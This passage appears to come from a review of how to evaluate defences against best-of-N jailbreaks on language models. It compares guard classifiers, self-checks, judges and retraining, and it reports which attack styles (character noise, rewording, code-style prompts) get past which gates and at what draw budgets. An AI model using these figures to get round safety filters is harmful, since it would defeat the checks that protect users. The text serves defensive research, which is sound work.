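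| Combination | Reduction in attack success | Change in answer quality | Added delay | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two prompt guards, including WildGuard | 86.7% | −9.6% | None | 1.2% |
| Two prompt guards and two answer guards | 94.6% | −7.8% | 0.48 s | 7.2–8.0% |
| Two prompt guards, a safety reminder and three answer guards | 97.4% | −9.2% | 2.16 s | 7.6–8.0% |

In the middle row, the prompt guards alone reduced success by 82.3% and the answer guards alone by 83.7%. If their failures had been unrelated, about 3% of the original success would have remained with both in place, but 5.4% did. This is a rough calculation because the figures average several attacks, but it suggests that the guards tend to miss some of the same cases. The attacks did not include best-of-N, and Luo and Han selected them for their success on undefended models. Attackers who adapt to the guards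 would probably do better.

A classifier gate and SAGE's self-check should overlap less, since the gate stops most fixed code-style prompts and SAGE stops most character noise. This is why Zhang and colleagues propose combining them. The combination has not been tested against the code-style attack with varied wording, which broke 57 of 100 behaviours behind Llama Guard 3 and 74 under SAGE. It would probably do better than either defence alone, since the same draw would have to get past both, but perhaps not by much. If the varied code-style prompts passed the gate as often as plain paraphrases did (30.6%), and then succeeded under SAGE as often as the fixed code-style prompt did (4.7%), about one draw in 70 would produce a harmful answer. That is within reach of an attacker with 100 draws, although some behaviours would resist much longer than others.

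The effect on honest users is also unknown, and Zhang and colleagues name the refusal of harmless requests as the next thing to measure. There is some reason for caution, because the layered defence of Bayoumi and colleagues raised refusals of harmless XSTest prompts by 10 percentage points on Qwen and nearly 18 on Llama.

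## The gate as a baseline and how to test one

A normaliser with a ready-made classifier is a good baseline for judging other defences against best-of-N, although it does not stop a patient attacker. It is cheap, and it works in front of any target because it needs no access to the weights. Without such a baseline, a new defence can look impressive just because its designers compare it with an undefended model. Llama Guard 3, as Meta released it, cut the number of behaviours that character noise broke on Llama-3.1-8B from 89 to 16, so a new method that cut the number to 20 would do worse than something any operator can download.

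A researcher can also use the baseline to isolate what a new method adds, by testing the gate alone, the new method alone and the two together on the same behaviours. If the attack breaks as many behaviours with both defences as with the gate alone, the new method catches only what the gate already caught.

Almost any new defence would look good compared with the WildGuard gate, because character noise broke 78 behaviours behind it. Adding the normaliser to Llama Guard 3 seemed to help against the code-style attack but hurt against noise. A fair comparison would therefore test at least two classifiers, each with and without the normaliser, and use as the baseline the gate whose worst result across the attacks is best.

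### Earlier baselines

Researchers were testing simple defences before best-of-N existed. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, took standard kinds of defence from research on image classifiers and tested them as baselines against an attack that appends an optimised string of nonsense to a harmful request.

One was a perplexity filter, which blocks text that a language model rates as very improbable. It caught practically every attack prompt. When the attacker also optimised the string to look probable, the basic filter nearly always failed, but a version that checked the text in short stretches still caught about 80%. The filters flagged 6% to 9% of harmless prompts on average, which Jain and colleagues considered too many for a filter that drops whatever it flags. Scrambled spelling would probably trigger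 such a filter too, but a fluent paraphrase would not.

Another baseline used a language model to paraphrase each prompt before the target answered. On Vicuna, an open model, this cut the attack's success rate from 79% to 5%, the same rate as for plain requests with no attack. It also lowered the quality of ordinary answers by about 10%. Jain and colleagues thus measured both the success rate of plain requests and the loss of quality for honest users, and tests of a gate need the same two controls. They also proposed limiting how many times a simulated attacker may run a model, much as a budget of N draws does.

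Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) say in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* that many later studies of jailbreaks tested the target model without any filter. They placed filters before and after the target and counted an attack as successful only if both the prompt and the reply got through. Nearly all of the ten attacks they tried could be detected by at least one filter, so they think earlier studies may have overstated how well the attacks work in practice.

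"At least one filter" is a generous standard, because an operator has to choose a filter before knowing which attack it will face. With Llama-3.1-8B as the target, 76% of the prompts from one code-based attack got past OpenAI's moderation service at both stages, compared with 20% for Llama Guard and none for Meta's PromptGuard. The ten attacks tested did not include Best-of-N.

### Four measurements

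A test of a gate can start with the cheapest measurement and add components as it goes.

| Measurement | Runs the classifier | Runs the target | Needs a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse rate | No | No | No |
| Admissions | Yes | No | No |
| Coverage at stated budgets | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harmless prompts refused by the gate | Yes | No | No |

The collapse rate is the first thing to measure because it requires only the attack's prompts and the normaliser. Zhang and colleagues recommend measuring it instead of assuming a normaliser works, since theirs scored 0%. A high rate can mislead, because a normaliser that merges 90% of a hundred prompts still leaves the attacker ten different texts to try.

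The second step is to run the gate on the attack's prompts and count the behaviours it admits. The prompts should vary in several ways, such as noise, rewording, a fixed encoding and an encoding with varied wording, because WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 had opposite weaknesses. The count is an upper limit on coverage for those prompts, whichever target the operator uses, because the target cannot answer a request that never reaches it.

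Coverage has to be measured on the whole system. If the tester records the verdict on every draw, the exact formula gives coverage at any smaller budget without another run. The test also needs two controls at the same budget, one with no defence and one that resends the plain request. Nguyen and colleagues recommend the second because it separates the benefit of altering a prompt from the benefit of asking again. On Llama-3.1-8B without a defence, resending alone broke 52 behaviours, so if an attack broke 55, its alterations would have added little.

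Nguyen and colleagues also show why a result needs a stated budget. They compared an attack that uses a fictional scene with one that repeatedly rewrites the request. On Vicuna, rewriting led 64% to 32% when it could produce up to 25 replies and the fictional scene only one. When each could produce at most five, the fictional scene led 66% to 16%. The rewriting attack also ran fewer separate searches in the second comparison, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

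The last thing to measure is how often the gate refuses harmless prompts. Zhang and colleagues did not measure this, so it is unknown how often their gates would block honest users. All their test requests were harmful, so a gate that blocked every prompt would have scored perfectly. For an input gate, measuring these refusals takes about as little compute as counting the prompts it admits. An operator who combines the gate with a self-check such as SAGE must also run the target model, because the target can refuse too.

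Xin and colleagues' test set is a good model for this step. It pairs each of 417 harmful prompts with a harmless one on the same topic, so a filter that reacts to the topic alone will flag both. To test a gate against sampling attacks, a researcher could apply the attack's own scrambling, rewording and code format to the harmless prompts as well. Even if a gate refused none of the 417 harmless prompts, its true rate of wrong refusals could still be as high as about 0.9%.

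### Why a per-draw rate can mislead

On Gemma-2-9B, SAGE stopped 99.8% of code-style draws and Llama Guard 3 stopped 95.6%, so a single attempt was about nineteen times as likely to succeed against Llama Guard 3. But after 100 draws per behaviour, the attack had broken 12 behaviours against SAGE and 10 against Llama Guard 3.

SAGE allowed 23 harmful answers in 10,000 draws, spread across 12 behaviours, or about two each. Llama Guard 3 allowed 444, but across only 10 behaviours, or about 44 each. The hundreds of extra harmful answers therefore did not increase the number of behaviours on which a repeat attacker succeeded. The difference between 12 and 10 is too small to show which defence is better.

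"Stopped" also means different things in the two figures. Llama Guard 3 blocked 92.5% of the draws, and the target failed to give a harmful answer on another 3%. SAGE's 99.8% is based entirely on the target's responses. The figures can be used to compare the whole systems, but they don't show whether Llama Guard 3 or SAGE screens prompts more accurately.

Coverage at a single budget can hide differences too. In an earlier round of tests with SAGE, the code-style attack broke 22 behaviours on each of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.3-70B within 100 draws. It succeeded more often on Llama, with a median of 8 harmful answers per broken behaviour against 5 on Qwen. After 10 draws, coverage was 12.8% on Llama and 9.9% on Qwen. Reporting per-draw success along with coverage at two or three budgets shows how many behaviours an attacker can break and how quickly.

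### Draws that are not separate attempts

Coverage describes an attacker's chances only if the stored draws were separate attempts. Partway through their project, Zhang and colleagues discovered that their draws for the code-style attack were not. The attack sends one fixed prompt per behaviour, and they had been running the target at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed. Nothing in the attack or the target was meant to vary, so the hundred draws were one attempt repeated a hundred times.

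The replies still sometimes differed. The server processes requests in changing batches, which can slightly alter the model's calculations and occasionally its choice of words. Monteuuis and colleagues also found that some models' output varies at temperature 0. The coverage figures for the code-style attack therefore reflected accidental variation in the server, which an attacker's search would not reproduce. The per-draw figures remained valid as the success rate of a single attempt.

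Zhang and colleagues found the fault when they counted how many distinct prompts the attack had sent. Reading the replies would not have revealed it, because each one was a genuine answer from the model. They then checked 95 stored tests and found the same fault in six of the 18 from the latest round, as well as in some earlier rounds. They fixed it by setting the temperature to 1 for both attacks and rerunning all the main tests. Raising the temperature only for the code-style attack would have introduced a new difference between the two.

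They now recommend checking every best-of-N result by counting the distinct replies among the N draws for each behaviour, taking the median over all behaviours and dividing it by N. A value near 1 means the draws produced different replies. After the repair, the value was between 0.97 and 1.00 in the main tests.

A working gate also fails this check. It returns the same fixed message for every blocked prompt, so a gate that blocks 97 of 100 draws leaves at most four distinct replies. A target that refuses every request in nearly the same words can also produce a low value. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat a low value as a warning to investigate, because automatic rejection would discard results from the strongest defences. For a gate, it would make sense to count distinct prompts before the gate and distinct replies among the draws that pass.

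### The choice of judge

The choice of which replies count as harmful can change the result more than the defence does. In their experiment with plain requests, Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each request 100 times and scored the replies in several ways.

| Method of judging | Requests with at least one success |
|---|---|
| No listed refusal phrase in the reply | 100% |
| Classifier trained on human preferences | 80% |
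| Qwen3 with a published rubric | 50% |
| Informal reading by one of the researchers | About 42% |

The first method searches for phrases such as "I cannot" and counts any reply without them as a success, even if the reply is nonsense. In the same study, an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Hmong ranked first of eight by this method, with a 96.0% success rate, but last with Qwen3 as judge, with 2.7%. On Vicuna, 31 of the 50 final replies to this attack only translated the request back into English.

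An operator who runs a gate already has a guard model, which seems a more sensible judge, but its labels can differ from another judge's. Zhang and colleagues had the guard model WildGuard and their usual judge, gpt-5-mini, label the same 310,000 replies from 31 tests, and the two agreed on 87.6% of them. Much of that agreement is easy to reach because most replies in many tests are refusals. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, had a median of only 0.409 across the tests.

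Small disagreements between judges about single replies can lead to large differences in the number of behaviours reported as broken. If a judge wrongly flagged 1% of harmless replies at random, it would report about 63% of behaviours as broken after 100 draws, even if the target never gave a harmful answer. The largest gap between judges that Zhang and colleagues found was for character noise on Gemma-2-9B behind SemanticSmooth, the defence that votes over paraphrases. The number of broken behaviours was 41 with gpt-5-mini as the judge and 99 with WildGuard. SemanticSmooth often produces text that restates the request, and WildGuard tends to flag such text.

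WildGuard gave the higher count in 16 of the 17 tests where the two judges differed by at least five behaviours. The exception was the code-style attack on Qwen with SAGE, where WildGuard counted 12 and gpt-5-mini counted 22. Subtracting a fixed amount therefore cannot correct WildGuard's errors. A guard used as both gate and judge may also miss the same kind of harm twice.

A judge run with randomness can also give different verdicts on the same reply. Monteuuis and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 as a judge and counted an attack as successful only if ten verdicts in a row were "harmful". At temperature 0, repeated verdicts always agreed. When they raised the judge's temperature to 1, the success rate of an attack that works through a long conversation fell from 86% to 32%, though they used only ten prompts. Running the judge at temperature 0 avoids this variation, but it can still give the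 same wrong verdict every time.

The software that Zhang and colleagues used counts a failed call to the judge as "safe", so an outage looks like a successful defence. They therefore accepted a result only after checking that the run had finished properly, that it contained a verdict for all 10,000 draws and that the software could read every verdict.

### How much usable content the successes contain

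Even a judge that checks for completed tasks can count answers of little practical use as successes. Zhang and colleagues graded the 469 successful code-style draws against SAGE on Llama-3.1-8B. Of these, 53% had structure but no real content, for example only placeholders or a restatement of the task. Another 35% had some concrete content but lacked details a person would need, and 12% were specific enough to use.

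Some of the answers in the lowest group arguably should not have counted. Under the standard Zhang and colleagues used to label replies by hand, an answer that only restates the task is safe, but the main coverage figures include such answers.

They graded successes only from the tests with SAGE and from undefended targets. Noise succeeded on 78 behaviours with WildGuard in place, but nobody has measured how many of those produced usable answers. The share could differ from SAGE's, because the code-style format gives the target a template to fill in, whereas a scrambled request asks for an ordinary answer. An operator could grade the stored successes without running the target again.

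### Small numbers of successes

A strong defence leaves few successes, so coverage varies widely from run to run. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the code-style attack on SAGE with a different random seed, per-draw success changed by at most 0.32 percentage points on any of four targets. Coverage hardly changed on three of them, but on Gemma-2-9B it fell from 15 behaviours to 8. Each Gemma run had only about 20 successes, so the number of behaviours they covered depended largely on chance.

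Llama Guard 3's result against noise is also uncertain. The attack's 23 successful draws fell on 16 behaviours, and Zhang and colleagues did not repeat the gate tests with a second seed. A repeat could easily give a count several behaviours higher or lower.

Their published intervals do not fully reflect this uncertainty. They calculated the intervals by repeatedly drawing a random sample of the 100 behaviours and simulating new successes for each one from its measured rate. A behaviour that broke once in 100 draws has a 37% chance of showing no success in such a simulation, but a behaviour that never broke can never show a success. The intervals therefore tend to be too low. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with a true coverage of 63.4%, and the interval contained the true value in only 4% of cases. Its lower end was never above the true value, so they use the lower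 end as a cautious estimate of what an attack can achieve.

A defender needs a cautious upper bound, and the simulation behind the published intervals does not provide one. For noise against Llama Guard 3 alone, the published interval is 5 to 18 behaviours around a count of 16. An exact binomial interval, which treats each behaviour as a single yes-or-no result, is about 9 to 25. If an attack breaks none of 100 behaviours, the simulation gives an interval of exactly zero, whereas the exact method gives an upper limit of 3.6% for true coverage.

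Testing more behaviours would narrow the exact interval. Taking more draws per behaviour would show what a more persistent attacker could achieve, but it would not narrow the interval.

### Comparing a gate with a defence inside the model

In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) retrain the target model to refuse more reliably. Earlier research found that refusal in many models depends heavily on one direction in the model's internal activity, a pattern that is strong for harmful requests and weak for harmless ones. Jailbreak prompts often weaken this pattern. When Coalson and Hong removed it from Llama-3-8B, the model gave harmful answers to more than 90% of plain harmful requests.

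Their method finds such a direction, blocks it and trains the model to refuse without it. It then finds another direction and blocks both, and so on for ten rounds. This is meant to give the model several independent ways to refuse, so that it still refuses when an attack disables one. They call this "fail-closed", by analogy with safety systems that deny access when a part breaks. After training, removing all ten directions from Llama-3-8B raised the share of harmful answers only from 0% to 1%.

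They tested the retrained models against the published best-of-N attack and reported coverage at six budgets. The table shows three of those budgets and, for each model, the best of the four other training methods they tried. LAT trains a model to resist disturbances to its internal activity, and DeepRefusal trains it to keep refusing when a single refusal direction is blocked at random places.

| Model | Training | 1,200 draws | 3,600 draws | 7,200 draws |
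|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | Original | 91.4% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| Llama2-7B | LAT | 9.6% | 18.0% | 20.0% |
| Llama2-7B | Fail-closed | 8.4% | 12.7% | 14.0% |
| Gemma2-2B | Original | 73.9% | 81.3% | 82.0% |
| Gemma2-2B | DeepRefusal | 1.3% | 4.4% | 8.0% |
| Gemma2-2B | Fail-closed | 7.5% | 11.1% | 12.0% |

This evaluation follows much of the procedure for testing a gate. It reports coverage at stated budgets, includes an undefended control and compares the method with its closest rivals. Coalson and Hong also measured the effect on honest users. On 50 harmless XSTest prompts, the share answered fell from 72% to 46% for Llama2-7B and from 98% to 88% for Gemma2-2B. On 1,000 ordinary instructions, the drop was under two percentage points for both models. The retraining data included 200 other XSTest prompts, so the models had already been trained on similar questions.

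These figures are not directly comparable with the results for gates. Best-of-N kept 14% of its undefended coverage at 7,200 draws on the fail-closed Llama2-7B, and 18% at only 100 draws against Llama Guard 3 in front of Llama-3.1-8B. The two experiments used different target models, sets of requests and judges. They also tested different numbers of draws, which affects how much coverage an attack retains. On the fail-closed Llama2-7B, retention was 9% at 1,200 draws, and nobody has measured how far a gate's retention would rise with that many draws.

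Coalson and Hong compared their method only with other ways of training, so their results don't show whether retraining protects a model better than a gate would. To test this directly, one could put Llama Guard 3 in front of the original Llama2-7B and run the same attack on that system and on the fail-closed model, with the same requests, judge and budgets. Coalson and Hong regard defences outside the model as complementary to their own. A third test, with the gate in front of the fail-closed model, would show how much each defence adds to the other.
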